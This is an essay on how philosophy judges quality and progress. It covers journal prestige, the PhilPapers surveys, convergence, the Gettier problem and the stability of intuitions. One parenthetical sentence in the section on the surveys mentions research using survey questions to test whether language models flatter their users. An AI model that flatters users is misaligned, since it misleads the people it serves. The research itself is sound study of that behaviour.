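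If publishing became easy, universities would need another way to compare philosophers. Katzav and Vaesen suggest looking at how many readers an author reaches, how much discussion the work provokes and how well it handles objections. This would in effect give less weight to referees' judgments and more to citations and surviving objections. Philosophers from an unfashionable school could publish more easily, but their work might still get no replies.

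### What prestige is made of

Editors at *Mind* could have such influence only because philosophers cared so much about publishing there. Handfield and Zollman, in *Rejection Rates Should Not Be a Measure of Journal Quality*, suspect that philosophers judge a journal partly by how much it rejects. Dale Miller, a former journal editor, points out in the discussion of their article that a journal with s submissions and room for p papers will in the long run reject a share of (s − p)/s. With 600 submissions and room for 12 papers, that is 98%. If the 300 authors with the least chance of acceptance stopped submitting, the rate would fall to 96%, even though the journal would publish the same papers.

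Handfield and Zollman, with Julian García, modelled a journal that wants a high rejection rate for its own sake. Such a journal has little reason to referee carefully, because it doesn't matter which papers it rejects. It even benefits from some errors. If referees were completely predictable, people with weak papers would stop submitting them, and the journal would have fewer papers to reject. The model contains only one journal, and Tom Hurka asked in the discussion what evidence there is that any philosophy editor wants rejections for their own sake. One commenter replied that editors had turned down his papers after referees recommended revision, and had told him they wanted to keep acceptance rates low.

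Philosophers may also get their opinions of journals partly from one another. Another commenter, who works in aesthetics, says he struggles to rank the most famous general journals because they publish almost nothing in his area. He suspects that most people who fill in such surveys just report the ranking they have absorbed. Boudewijn de Bruin's survey of journal quality, with 351 respondents, found that authors affiliated with a journal rated it higher than others did. This may be because they are loyal to the journal, or because people submit to journals they already admire.

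Prestige may also matter when departments hire. Healy thinks that a young philosopher who seems promising to senior people in conversation can get further than in most other disciplines, and that some get quite far with very few publications. Helen De Cruz argues that prestige bias works against women, philosophers of colour and people from poorer backgrounds, and so distorts the profession's judgments of quality. If well-placed philosophers then become editors and referees, their standing may affect whose work gets published and discussed.

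But prestige could partly reflect quality. Authors usually send what they think is their best work to the most admired journals first, and an editor with 600 submissions has more good papers to choose from than one with 60. The most prestigious departments may also recruit the best philosophers. Quality could then explain why articles in elite journals get about three times as many citations as those in unranked ones. But the gap could also arise because people read the elite journals first, and the experiment with the Nobel laureate's name shows that a famous name can change a referee's verdict on an identical text.

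One way to separate these explanations would be to track citations of authors' older papers after they move to a more prestigious department. The move can't improve a paper that is already in print, so if its citations rise, some of the increase is probably due to prestige. Researchers would have to compare these papers with similar ones by people who didn't move, because departments like to hire someone whose work is just becoming popular.

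Researchers could also remove authors' and journals' names from published articles and ask philosophers to rate them. Specialists would recognise some of the articles, and the ratings would still be opinions. Readers might learn more by checking a sample from elite and unranked journals for mistakes that don't depend on taste, such as invalid steps, misquoted opponents and false factual premises. This would resemble the comparison in psychology, where the most prestigious journals had about half as many serious statistical errors as the least prestigious. A similar difference in philosophy would favour the elite journals, but wouldn't show that more of their conclusions were true.

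## Surveys of what philosophers believe

Journals and citations show what philosophers discuss, but not what they believe. David Bourget and David Chalmers, who run the research database PhilPapers, surveyed philosophers about their views in 2009 and 2020. Answers were anonymous unless a respondent chose otherwise, so respondents had little to gain by giving answers that would please a referee or a future employer.

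### The two surveys

*What Do Philosophers Believe?* (Bourget and Chalmers 2013) describes the first survey. Bourget and Chalmers put 30 questions to the 1,972 regular faculty members of 99 leading departments, 80 of which were in the US or the UK, and 931 people (47.2%) answered. Each question came with two to four short answers, such as "theism or atheism", and people could accept an answer or lean towards it. They could also accept more than one answer, reject all of them, call the question unclear, say that there was no fact of the matter, or say that they didn't know the topic well enough. The published results usually group these replies as "other".

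The second survey was broader. Bourget and Chalmers invited 7,685 philosophers, including people around the world who publish in English, and 1,785 completed it, or 23%. It had 100 questions, including the original 30. Everyone got the same 40 main questions and ten drawn at random from the other 60, and could answer more if they liked. (AI researchers have since used some of these questions to test whether language models flatter their users.)

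Bourget and Chalmers, in *On the Results of the PhilPapers Surveys*, consider the first survey's response rate high enough for reasonable inferences about the target group, though they allow for some selection bias. The second survey's response rate was half as high. Specialists in metaphysics, epistemology and related areas made up a share of respondents about one and a half times their share of the people invited. For women the ratio was about three-quarters, and for specialists in traditions such as Asian or continental philosophy it was about half. When Bourget and Chalmers reweighted the answers for gender and specialism, few results changed by more than three points, though the share who think true contradictions are impossible fell by almost ten.

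Reweighting can't correct for whatever makes one epistemologist answer the survey and another ignore it. Someone who thinks "empiricism or rationalism" is a hopeless question is probably less willing to answer a hundred like it, so the surveys may overstate how many philosophers take sides. The questions also come mostly from English-speaking analytic philosophy.

The table shows what percentage accepted or leaned towards the two most popular answers to eight of the main questions in 2020. It leaves out people who skipped the question or didn't know the topic.

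| Question | Most popular answer | Runner-up |
|---|---|---|
| Is there an external world that we can know about? | Yes, 79.5% | Reality depends on minds, 6.6% |
| Should one divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one? | Yes, 63.4% | No, 13.3% |
| Is there a God? | No, 66.9% | Yes, 18.9% |
| Do we have free will? | Yes, and it is compatible with determinism, 59.2% | Yes, but it is incompatible with determinism, 18.8% |
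| Is moral realism true? | Yes, 62.1% | No, 26.1% |
| Is the mind physical? | Yes, 51.9% | No, 32.1% |
| Newcomb's problem: one box or two? | Two, 39.0% | One, 31.2% |
| Is aesthetic value objective? | Yes, 43.5% | No, 40.6% |

In Newcomb's problem, you can take a closed box alone or take it along with an open box containing $1,000. A very reliable predictor has put $1 million in the closed box if she expected you to take only that box, and nothing if she expected you to take both. One-boxers and two-boxers agree that people who take one box tend to leave richer. Two-boxers reply that the million is already there or it isn't, so taking both boxes always gets you $1,000 more than taking one, and that the predictor is rewarding irrational people. So although somebody could count the winnings, the count wouldn't settle which choice is rational.

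Some of the support in these surveys is tentative. In 2009, about two-thirds of the respondents who favoured the view that aesthetic value is objective only leaned towards it. Support for atheism was firmer, with 61.9% of respondents accepting it outright and 11.0% leaning towards it.

### What changed in eleven years

For the main comparison over time, Bourget and Chalmers used the 2020 answers of 648 people at 100 departments similar to the original ones. PhilPeople, the website that hosts the results, also compares the same departments and the same people across the two years. The usual measure of change is a *swing*. A view's relative strength is its share of respondents minus the average share of all the listed answers to that question, and

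swing = relative strength in 2020 − relative strength in 2009.

| View | Swing at comparable departments | Swing among the same people |
|---|---|---|
| Invariantism about knowledge claims | −7.5 | −5.4 |
| Non-classical logic | +6.7 | +4.8 |
| Contextualism about knowledge claims | +5.1 | +4.1 |
| Externalism about moral motivation | +4.4 | 0 |
| A priori knowledge exists | +4.3 | −1.5 |
| Don't divert the trolley | +3.1 | +5.9 |

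Contextualists think the truth of "she knows" depends on the standards of the conversation, and invariantists deny this. Externalists about moral motivation think someone can sincerely judge an act wrong without feeling any motivation to avoid it. A priori knowledge is knowledge that doesn't rest on experience.

The first three rows include the survey's largest swing, which isn't very large. A swing towards a view can also just mean that its rival lost ground. For example, non-classical logic, which gives up some standard rule or principle of logic, rose only from 15.4% to 17.0%, while classical logic fell from 51.6% to 39.8% and "other" answers rose by ten points. Part of that fall may be due to the survey's form, because the second survey made it easier to endorse several answers, and people who did so aren't counted towards any one view in the comparison.

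The questionnaire may also explain the trolley result. The 2020 survey added a case in which one can save the five only by pushing a man off a footbridge. Among respondents who took a side, 89% of those who answered the trolley question first would divert the trolley, compared with 78% of those who answered the footbridge question first. The 2009 survey had no footbridge question. If about half the respondents in 2020 saw it first, it would have lowered overall support for diverting the trolley by about six points. Among those who took a side at comparable departments, support fell by about five points between the two surveys.

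Opinion sometimes shifted between the surveys because different people answered. In 2009 internalists about moral motivation outnumbered externalists by 34.9% to 29.8%. By 2020 externalists led by 33.2% to 29.6%, yet the people who answered both surveys were evenly split each time. Belief in a priori knowledge rose from 71.1% to 74.8% at comparable departments but fell from 73.9% to 71.5% among people who answered both surveys. Bourget and Chalmers think the arrival of younger philosophers explains much of this kind of difference, but not all of it. Support for invariantism, however, fell from 31.5% to 22.8% among people who answered both surveys, so some of them either changed their minds or chose a different answer to express the same opinion.

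Most swings among the same people were under two points. Bourget and Chalmers say this tends to confirm the common impression that philosophers don't often change their views. But a swing is a net figure, so if a tenth of respondents gave up physicalism and another tenth adopted it, the swing would be zero even though a fifth had changed their minds.

It is hard to say whether generational turnover or individual changes of mind would be better evidence of truth. Younger philosophers have less invested in old positions, so good arguments may persuade them more easily. But departments choose which young philosophers to hire, and a view can disappear from a journal, as idealism did from *Mind*, while still being defended elsewhere. A philosopher who changes her mind in mid-career may be responding to a better argument or just following her peers.

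### Specialists as a test

If philosophers learn the truth by studying a question, specialists should answer it differently from other philosophers, and the survey shows such differences. In 2020, leaving out "other" answers, 78% of philosophers of religion believed in God, compared with 17% of other philosophers. In Newcomb's problem, 23% of decision theorists would take one box, compared with 46% of other philosophers. Among epistemologists, 50% favoured contextualism about knowledge claims, compared with 71% of other philosophers.

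The higher rate of belief in God among philosophers of religion could mean that the arguments for God are better than most philosophers realise, but a selection effect could produce exactly the same figures. Suppose that 45 of 1,000 philosophy students will specialise in philosophy of religion. In one case, 200 of the students believe in God, 35 of these believers enter the field along with ten atheists, and nobody changes their mind. In another, 173 believe in God, including only eight of the future specialists, but studying the arguments converts 27 of the other 37. In both cases, 35 of the 45 specialists (78%) and 165 of the other 955 (17%) end up believing in God.

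Researchers cannot distinguish these two histories by surveying philosophers only after they have specialised. They would have to ask students what they believe before specialising, and again some years later. Selection very likely plays some part in philosophy of religion, since believers have an obvious reason to find the subject worth a career.

Selection by prior opinion is a less plausible explanation for the gap on Newcomb's problem. Few people can have gone into decision theory because of their view on the problem, and in 2009 almost a quarter of all respondents said they weren't familiar enough with it to answer. Expertise could explain the gap, but so could teaching. Students may pick up two-boxing from their teachers as the standard view in the field, in which case their agreement is much weaker evidence than the jury theorem would suggest for independent judges. The size of the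 gap is also uncertain, because only 48 decision theorists answered the question in 2020.

The strangest of the three results concerns knowledge claims. Between the two surveys the profession moved towards contextualism, even though epistemologists favour it less than other philosophers do. If general opinion followed specialists' findings after a delay, we would expect it to move away from contextualism. Perhaps non-specialists took contextualism to mean only that context matters in some way, and so weren't disagreeing with the epistemologists.

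Deferring to epistemologists wouldn't help here anyway, because they are evenly divided. Logicians are also more divided about classical logic than other philosophers are, with 54% of logicians in favour compared with 73% of the others. Studying a question sometimes shows people that it was badly put, and in 2009 specialists were slightly more likely than others to reject the choice of answers altogether (15.4% against 12.2%).

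### What philosophers think other philosophers think

Alongside the first survey, Bourget and Chalmers ran a "metasurvey", which asked philosophers to predict the results. PhilPapers reports that 727 people took part, including 216 from the target group. Nearly everyone expected too few "other" answers. Even with those answers excluded, the target group's guesses were wrong by an average of about 15 percentage points, which is the difference between a 65–35 majority and an even split.

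Respondents expected philosophers to be evenly divided about the analytic–synthetic distinction, which separates sentences that are true because of what they mean, such as "all bachelors are unmarried", from sentences that are true because of how the world is. But 71% of those who took sides accepted the distinction. W. V. Quine's attack on it is among the best-known papers of the twentieth century, and respondents may have assumed the attack had succeeded. They also expected 68% to call aesthetic value subjective, but only 46% did. On four questions, the average guess was wrong about which view was most popular.

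On sixteen others, they predicted the right majority but underestimated its size. Some of this may be ordinary caution, because a person who has no idea will guess near 50%. They did much better on a few questions, and were almost exactly right on Newcomb's problem. On average, they underestimated support for their own views by 2.5 points, though one might expect people to overestimate it.

These errors matter because philosophers act on them. Bourget and Chalmers suggest that received wisdom depends less on what most philosophers believe than on what most of them think the majority believes. Suppose an author accepts the analytic–synthetic distinction but leaves it out of a paper because she thinks nearly everyone rejects it. The paper is then worse by her own standards, and its readers have one more reason to think that nobody uses the distinction any more. A fashion could last for years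 this way after most philosophers had privately stopped agreeing with it.

Typical guesses were also off by about twice the largest change in opinion between 2009 and 2020. Without a survey, a philosopher who feels that opinion is shifting is therefore poorly placed to know whether it is.

### Whether philosophers converge on the truth

Chalmers used the 2009 results in "Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?" (2015). On his website's list of *papers on metaphilosophy*, he gives its central notion as "convergence to the truth on the big questions". His thesis is that philosophers as a group have not converged to any large extent in this way, and the core of the argument is short:

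1. If most philosophers had converged on the true answers to the big questions, most of them would agree on those answers.
2. They don't agree. With undecided and intermediate replies removed, the split is typically somewhere between 50–50 and 70–30.
3. So most of them have not converged on the true answers.

If philosophers split 60–40 between two incompatible answers, we can tell that at least 40% of them are wrong, and possibly 60%, without knowing who is right. But if they agreed, that wouldn't show that their answer was true.

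The argument also assumes that each question has one right answer. An anti-realist about morality can deny this for moral disputes, but denying it is much less attractive for questions such as whether there is a God.

Chalmers argues that we should take the big questions people debated in the past and see how many have since been settled. Today's big questions are bound to be unanswered in any field, and physicists, for example, don't agree about string theory. Physics does well by Chalmers's standard. Peter van Inwagen, whose work Chalmers is developing, observes that physicists have a large body of settled theory besides the questions they still dispute, whereas almost everything in philosophy is disputed.

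Comparing the 2009 and 2020 surveys can hint at whether philosophers are slowly converging. The 2009 survey had 21 questions with just two listed answers. Excluding "other" replies, the more popular answer to these questions averaged about 67% in 2009 and about 67% at comparable departments in 2020. Its share grew on nine of the questions and shrank on twelve. These figures show no sign of convergence, though eleven years isn't long in philosophy.

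Some philosophers think Chalmers looks for agreement on the wrong claims. Bryan Frances argues that philosophers agree on many claims that are more modest, such as that some consideration counts against a theory, or that anyone who accepts certain premises must give up a certain conclusion. They may also agree that an answer is wrong while disagreeing about what should replace it. The 2020 survey offers some support for this, since only 4.6% accepted David Lewis's view that other possible worlds are concrete things like our own. But there is less agreement than its reputation suggests on the usual example of a negative result, that knowledge is not justified true belief. Almost 24% accepted or leaned towards the supposedly refuted analysis, and it got 20% even among epistemologists who chose one of the listed answers.

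Frances's case is stronger for conditional claims, which readers can check much as they would check steps in a proof. But from such claims we learn only what we would have to believe if there were a God or if the mind were physical. Most people who ask about these subjects want to know whether there is a God and whether the mind is physical.

Daniel Stoljar, who defends a "reasonable optimism", argues that philosophers have answered many of the big questions of the past, and that we fail to notice because new questions about the same topics have replaced them. An essay on OUPblog gives an example from the 1960s, when philosophers of history wondered how one historical event could cause another, given that causes require strict laws and history has none. The puzzle disappeared after Donald Davidson and others developed accounts of causation that tie causes less closely to laws.

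If those accounts are right, this is progress, and a survey limited to today's questions would miss it. But we still need some reason to think they are right. No experiment showed that causation can occur without strict laws of the relevant kind. The main sign of success is that philosophers stopped assuming that it requires them, so anyone who calls the problem solved is relying either on their own assessment of the arguments or on a shift in professional opinion.

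Another reply is that convergence is the wrong measure. In the 2020 survey, 55.8% of respondents chose understanding as the most important aim of philosophy and 42.2% chose truth or knowledge (they could choose more than one). About 70% thought that two people with the same evidence can rationally disagree. If understanding is the aim, readers may gain a lot from seeing the case for each side of a dispute, even if it is never settled. Most respondents thought there had been some progress, with 41.7% saying "a lot" and 46.6% "a little". This reply may defend the value of philosophy, but it doesn't make philosophers' opinions a better guide to which answers are true.

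*Are Philosophers Absurd?* (2026) starts from the worry that people spend years on narrow papers with few readers while the big questions stay open. It suggests looking for progress in small research communities rather than in the whole profession, and adds that in a sense many big questions may already have answers. A group can get further if its members don't have to defend their starting points against everyone else. But people who reject those starting points will tend to join some other group, so a selection effect would produce agreement inside a small community. Philosophers of religion show how far such a group's opinion can be from everyone else's.

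Bourget and Chalmers don't claim that a view's popularity is evidence for it. In 2013 they compared the idea to relying on scientists about climate change, but declined to endorse it because philosophy seems to converge less than science. When they reported the second survey, they again said it was unclear whether philosophy tends to converge on the truth. They claimed only that their results were useful for history and for philosophers who appeal to what their colleagues think.

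Philosophers' survey answers may also differ from the views they defend in print. Alexandra Plakias argues that there is nothing wrong with publishing a philosophical argument one doesn't believe. Zach Barnett begins with the worry that widespread disagreement among experts may make it irrational to believe one's own controversial views. He thinks a philosopher can still defend such a view sincerely if her reasoning supports it when she sets aside what everyone else thinks. If many philosophers defend views they don't believe, counting published defences of a view will overstate how many people believe it.

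Some survey respondents who "lean towards" a view may mean only that they have an inclination of Barnett's kind. That would make the results more useful as evidence, because the answers would be more independent of one another, though still not fully independent.

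## Case histories: what it shows when an argument survives counterexamples

The view that knowledge is justified true belief still had supporters in the 2020 survey, nearly sixty years after Edmund Gettier published his counterexamples to it. Philosophers have spent much of that time trying to repair or replace the view. They published their attempts, so we can trace what effect each counterexample had.

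### The analysis of knowledge

An analysis of knowledge completes the sentence "someone knows that p if and only if ..." with conditions that are each necessary and together sufficient. The traditional analysis has three:

1. p is true.
2. The person believes that p.
3. The person is justified in believing that p.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gettier Problems* calls this a generic analysis, which leaves epistemologists to fill in details such as what counts as justification.

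In Gettier's first case, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. Smith has strong evidence that Jones will get it, and he has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. He infers that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. But Smith will get the job, and he also happens to have ten coins in his pocket. In the second case, Smith has strong evidence that Jones owns a Ford. He infers that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona, although he has no idea where Brown is. Jones doesn't own a Ford, but Brown is in Barcelona. In both cases Smith has a justified true belief, but most readers judge that he doesn't have knowledge.

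Gettier needed to assume that a person can be justified in believing something false, and that valid inference from one justified belief leads to another. A defender of the analysis could reject the first assumption, but Williamson (2023) points out in *Overfitting and Degrees of Freedom*, a draft chapter of his book *Overfitting and Heuristics in Philosophy*, that the truth condition would be redundant if only true beliefs could be justified.

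An early repair added a fourth condition, that the person doesn't reason through any false step, or "false lemma". This deals with both of Gettier's cases, since Smith relied on the falsehoods that Jones would get the job and that Jones owned a Ford. But the condition seems to rule out some ordinary knowledge. If a lecturer counts 53 people in a room of 52 and concludes that her 100 handouts will be enough, she has reasoned from a falsehood, but she surely knows that she has enough.

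The repair also seems to count some beliefs as knowledge when they aren't. In a case that Alvin Goldman published in 1976 and credited to Carl Ginet, Henry is driving through an area where, unknown to him, the locals have put up many barn fronts with nothing behind them. He happens to look at the one real barn and believes it is a barn. He sees it clearly and doesn't infer anything from a falsehood, but he would have been wrong if he had looked at any of the others. As John Turri notes in *Is Knowledge Justified True Belief?*, intuitions divide over whether Henry knows, though many philosophers treat the case as a counterexample. So some epistemologists will think the case refutes a theory on which Henry knows, and others won't.

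Later repairs replaced or supplemented justification with something else, and critics found cases against those too:

| Condition added to true belief | Case against it |
|---|---|
| The fact itself causes the belief. | The real barn causes Henry's belief, but many people judge that he doesn't know. |
| No further truth would undermine the person's reasons. | You see Tom steal a book. Unknown to you, his mother has lied to the police that his twin did it. Hearing what she said would undermine your reasons, but you seem to know that Tom did it. |
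| The person would not hold the belief if it were false. | The locals can't make red fakes, and Henry sees a red barn. The condition implies that he knows it is a red barn but not that it is a barn. |
| The person could not easily have been wrong. | A broken thermometer gives random readings, but a hidden helper keeps adjusting the room to match them. Someone who trusts it couldn't easily be wrong, but doesn't seem to know the temperature. |

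In 1994 Linda Zagzebski explained why new counterexamples kept appearing. One can start with a belief that meets the proposed extra condition but is false through bad luck, then change the story so that a second piece of luck makes it true. This recipe works on any analysis whose extra condition can be met by a false belief. Some philosophers concluded that whatever turns true belief into knowledge must guarantee truth. *Infallibilism and Gettier's Legacy* (Howard-Snyder, Howard-Snyder and Feit 2003) examines three arguments for this conclusion, including the argument that the Gettier problem is otherwise insoluble, and rejects all three.

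Williamson thinks the search itself was a mistake. He argues that any chain of analyses has to stop somewhere, so it might as well stop at knowledge. In his 2000 book *Knowledge and its Limits*, he proposed that knowledge is the most general mental state one can have only towards truths. Seeing that it is raining and remembering that it rained are more specific states of this kind. He also uses knowledge to explain other things, proposing for instance that one should assert only what one knows.

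*What Good are Counterexamples?* (Weatherson 2003) gives the best-known case for keeping the traditional analysis. In it, Weatherson objects that knowledge can hardly be one of the basic facts of the universe, and that if someone knows something, this must be because of other facts about her and her surroundings. But he concedes that these facts may not add up to a definition anyone could write down, so the objection doesn't count against everything Williamson says.

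Sixty years of work taught epistemologists a good deal about what their proposed conditions on knowledge imply. They learned that a rule against false steps in reasoning doesn't exclude luck in a person's surroundings, and that under the third condition in the table, someone can know that there is a red barn without knowing that there is a barn. These results hold however we judge the cases. But epistemologists still don't agree on what knowledge is, or even on whether Henry knows that he is looking at a barn.

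### A defeat that didn't last

The traditional analysis kept some supporters, but metaphysics, the study of what there is and what it is fundamentally like, came closer to disappearing from some circles. In the 1920s and 1930s the logical positivists, centred on Vienna, argued from the verification principle that most metaphysical claims were meaningless because no observation could test them. A young philosopher who trusted the positivists had no reason to work out which metaphysical theory was true.

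The argument lost its force as philosophers gave up the principle, and new tools made metaphysics attractive again. Between 1959 and 1963 Saul Kripke developed exact rules for reasoning about necessity, in which a claim is necessary if it is true in every relevant possible world. He later argued that water is necessarily H₂O, even though chemists had to discover this by experiment, so necessity could not depend only on how we use words. By the 1980s David Lewis was defending a detailed theory of what possible worlds are, and his critics answered with rival theories instead of calling the question meaningless.

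A philosopher who judged positions by whether they survived objections would have dismissed metaphysics in 1940 and taken it seriously in 1985. This shows that a field can treat a position as dead because of an argument it later rejects, but not that metaphysical claims are true. Philosophers still disagree about metaphysics. In her 2025 book *Rethinking Metaphysics*, Amie Thomasson again argues that there are no deep metaphysical truths to discover. Williamson (2026), in a review also titled *Rethinking Metaphysics*, replies that this claim itself looks like a deep metaphysical truth. Critics made a similar objection to the verification principle, which no observation seemed to support or refute.

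### Whether philosophical arguments ever succeed

Lewis wrote in 1983 that nobody ever refutes a philosophical theory conclusively, though he added that Gödel and Gettier may have done it. In his view, a theory can nearly always survive an objection if its defenders accept some drawback, such as having to deny something that seems obvious. Philosophers then have to decide which drawbacks are worth accepting. His own theory of possible worlds implies that there really are talking donkeys, in worlds we can never visit, and he accepted this because he thought the theory explained so much. Daniel Greco's essay *Biting Bullets* discusses another serious drawback, having to accept that a single hair marks the boundary between being bald and not.

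Peter van Inwagen also thinks there are no conclusive arguments for substantive philosophical theses. Hu's *Must a Successful Argument Convert an Ideal Audience?* describes van Inwagen's test for success. Two debaters argue in front of an audience that has no opinion on the question and no wish for either side to win. Everyone present is as intelligent, logical and honest as possible, and has unlimited time. An argument succeeds if its defender can use it to convert the audience despite the best efforts of an ideal opponent.

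Van Inwagen chose this test because he thought that requiring an argument to convert the opponent would be too demanding. According to *Evil and Philosophical Failure*, he very much doubted that any argument for a substantive conclusion could do that, however rational the opponent was. But he also argues that disagreement among philosophers gives us good reason to think that no such argument has passed his own test.

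Kelly and McGrath (2017), in *Are There any Successful Philosophical Arguments?*, reject both the test and the conclusion he draws from it. Hu reports that they challenge the test by imagining an obviously valid argument for an important conclusion from premises that everyone knows. Such an argument would surely be a success, but a perfectly rational audience would have drawn the conclusion before the debate began, so nobody would be left to convert. Hu replies that a perfectly logical person might know two things without ever having thought of them together. Someone may know that flowers are the reproductive organs of plants and that people put flowers on graves, yet never have formed the belief that people put reproductive organs on graves.

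Kelly and McGrath's other criticism matters more for judging real debates. They argue that even if van Inwagen's test is right, actual disagreement among philosophers is not good evidence that every argument fails it. This seems at least partly right, because real philosophers have limited time and reputations to protect, so a good argument may fail to persuade them. But the same facts make it hard to tell which arguments would have passed, which makes the test of little use for scoring actual papers.

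An argument with a false conclusion could also pass van Inwagen's test, because his ideal audience shares the common beliefs of its time and culture, some of which may be false. The same argument could therefore succeed in one century and fail in another, as van Inwagen accepts in the case of an argument that space is infinite.

Ballantyne (2013), in *Knockdown Arguments*, reaches a similar conclusion with a different definition. He calls an argument knockdown if anyone who understood it, and had no reason to doubt that they did, would be strongly irrational not to accept its conclusion. Agreement is neither necessary nor sufficient, because experts can be biased or unaware of the argument. The conclusion doesn't have to be true either. Nineteenth-century physicists plausibly had knockdown arguments that light travels through the ether, an invisible medium that does not exist.

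Ballantyne also doubts that one can believe in knockdown arguments in other fields while denying that there are any in philosophy. His example is the established fact that the pianist Oscar Peterson was born in 1925, which entails the philosophical thesis that the world was not created five minutes ago. Someone might object that historians simply assume that the past is real and philosophers can't. Ballantyne replies that van Inwagen himself relies on scientific results when he does philosophy. Even so, arguments like this establish only conclusions that hardly anyone doubts outside philosophical discussion. They provide no knockdown argument about free will, or about whether Henry knows that he is looking at a barn.

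### Fitting a theory to faulty verdicts

Weatherson begins with an odd difference between ethics and epistemology. Utilitarians hold that the right act is whichever produces the most welfare, which can imply that we should punish an innocent person. Ethicists count this against utilitarianism but rarely treat it as an immediate refutation, whereas epistemologists normally do treat a Gettier case as one. So a theory in ethics can survive a counterexample of a kind that would make epistemologists reject a theory of knowledge, simply because people in the two fields argue differently.

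Weatherson thinks the epistemologists are usually the ones making the mistake. He says that intuitions about cases have often been wrong, and that we have no good way to calibrate them, whereas Galileo could check his telescope by looking at distant mountains on earth and then walking up to them. Ernest Sosa has objected that we can't calibrate perception as a whole either. Weatherson answers that we can at least check sight against touch, but it is hard to see how to divide intuitions into kinds that could check each other.

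He therefore proposes to judge a theory by four things together:

- how many intuitions about cases it contradicts, and how strong they are
- whether it has unacceptable theoretical consequences
- whether it picks out something theoretically important
- how simple it is

Gilbert Ryle thought that scratching one's head is neither voluntary nor involuntary. Paul Grice explained that it merely sounds odd to call such an ordinary act voluntary when nobody has suggested that anything was wrong with it. Grice's theory contradicts an intuition, but it is simpler and explains where the intuition came from. Weatherson argues that, similarly, knowledge might be justified true belief even though Gettier cases don't seem to be cases of knowledge. He calls this possible, though perhaps not likely.

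Williamson compares the usual method to a scientific community that permanently abandons a theory after one contrary observation. Sooner or later somebody will make a mistaken observation, and the community will throw away a correct theory and never return to it. How much does this matter in philosophy? If our accepted verdicts on cases are wrong 10% of the time, independently of one another, a true theory will agree with all of 20 verdicts with probability

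0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12.

So a true theory agrees with all 20 verdicts only about 12% of the time, and on average it faces two apparent counterexamples. The other 88% of the time, at least one verdict is wrong, so any theory that agrees with all of them is false.

Tolerating a few conflicts works much better, at least under these assumptions. If we reject a theory only when it conflicts with more than four of the 20 verdicts, we keep the true theory about 96% of the time. A theory that gives the wrong answer in eight of the 20 cases survives only about 0.2% of the time. The rule works less well against a false theory that is wrong in only two or three cases, and philosophers would need some other reason, such as simplicity, to choose between it and the true theory.

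The temptation is to adjust the theory until it fits every verdict. Scientists call this *overfitting*, which means matching every data point, errors included, so that the theory becomes less accurate in general. Williamson illustrates it with curves. Through any n points with different x-values one can draw a curve whose equation has n adjustable numbers, such as

y = a + bx + cx² + dx³

for four points. The true relationship might be y = x, but someone measures 0, 1, 2 and 4 at x = 0, 1, 2 and 3, so the last reading is one too high. The curve that fits all four points exactly is

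y = x + x(x − 1)(x − 2)/6.

At x = 10 it predicts 130, when the right answer is 10. The best-fitting straight line misses all four points slightly but predicts 12.8. Because the line is less flexible, it also makes the bad reading easier to notice.

Williamson thinks that post-Gettier epistemology shows the same symptoms. Defenders of an analysis added another condition with "and" when a case suggested that it was too weak, and an alternative with "or" when a case suggested that it was too strong. The results were so complicated that ordinary speakers could hardly follow them, let alone use them whenever they said that somebody knew something, and there was soon a counterexample to each new analysis. Powers says in *Moral Overfitting* that ethical theories are worryingly susceptible to the same problem.

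But Williamson does not think overfitting led philosophers to throw out the right analysis of knowledge, because he doubts there was a right analysis. He says anyone who blames the Gettier verdicts on a faulty rule of thumb should say what the rule is, give independent evidence that people use it, show how it produces the verdicts, and explain why "know" still refers to justified true belief. He knows of no promising attempt to do all this.

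Williamson also has an argument against the traditional analysis that relies less on single cases. Suppose that whenever a person justifiably believes something, B, she also justifiably believes "T or B" for any truth T. Even if B is false, "T or B" is true because T is, so the analysis implies that she knows it. Conversely, anything she knows on this analysis is both true and justifiably believed, so it can serve as both T and B. She therefore knows exactly those propositions that join a truth to one of her justified beliefs with "or", as in Gettier's second case. Williamson concludes that the analysis makes knowledge an artificial category that the word "know" is unlikely to pick out. He acknowledges that real people may not believe every such consequence of their beliefs, but he thinks an analysis that gives such awkward results in a simple model is unlikely to give better ones in a complicated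 model.

According to Moti Mizrahi, a counterexample by itself shows only that either the theory is false or the test relies on a false assumption, such as that intuitive judgments are a good guide to the subject. People often draw a stronger conclusion. An independent argument against the theory, such as Williamson's, makes it more reasonable to reject the theory rather than the assumption.

### How stable the verdicts are

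Psychologists can measure whether verdicts on cases change for irrelevant reasons, although we can't measure how often those verdicts are wrong. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, gave professional philosophers and two comparison groups pairs of moral cases in different orders. The order should make no difference to what is right, but it affected the philosophers' verdicts about as much as the comparison groups'.

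One pair was the trolley and footbridge cases, which the 2020 survey also used. People who read the footbridge case first were more likely to judge diverting the trolley and pushing the man morally equivalent. The order also influenced whether philosophers afterwards endorsed general principles, including the doctrine of double effect. This doctrine says that causing a harm as a side effect can be permissible even when causing it as a means would be wrong. Philosophers often cite the difference between the two cases to support the doctrine, so it is worrying that changing the order changes how many of them accept it.

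In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise, and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) made some participants wait and consider other ways of describing the case before they answered. This didn't reduce the effect of the order in which cases were presented. The effect was no smaller among specialists in ethics or people who said they already had a stable opinion. Participants also chose between treatments for a deadly disease. People's preferences in this choice change when the same outcome is described as saving some people or as letting the rest die, and the wording influenced philosophers as much as other academics. According to *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (2021), a guest post on Daily Nous, later studies have confirmed such order effects.

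However, Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that the order of the cases affected judgments about diverting the trolley more than judgments about pushing the man. Order can also change how many people give a verdict without changing the majority verdict. In the 2020 survey, most philosophers who took a side would divert the trolley whichever case they saw first. Order effects are therefore good evidence that individual philosophers' verdicts are unstable, but weaker evidence that the profession would reverse its verdict on a well-known case.

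In 2001 Jonathan Weinberg, Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich reported that American students of East Asian and South Asian descent were more likely than those of European descent to say that a person in a Gettier case has knowledge. If the finding had held up, most epistemologists' judgment that the counterexample was decisive might have reflected little more than their upbringing.

Later attempts to repeat the result failed to find the difference. In *Gettier Across Cultures* (2017), Machery, Stich and colleagues found the usual verdict in Brazil, India, Japan and the United States, which undermined a finding Stich had made famous. They suggest that the verdict may reflect an innate way of thinking about knowledge that people everywhere share. Machery (2017) and other researchers later looked for the same verdict at 24 sites in 23 countries, using 17 languages.

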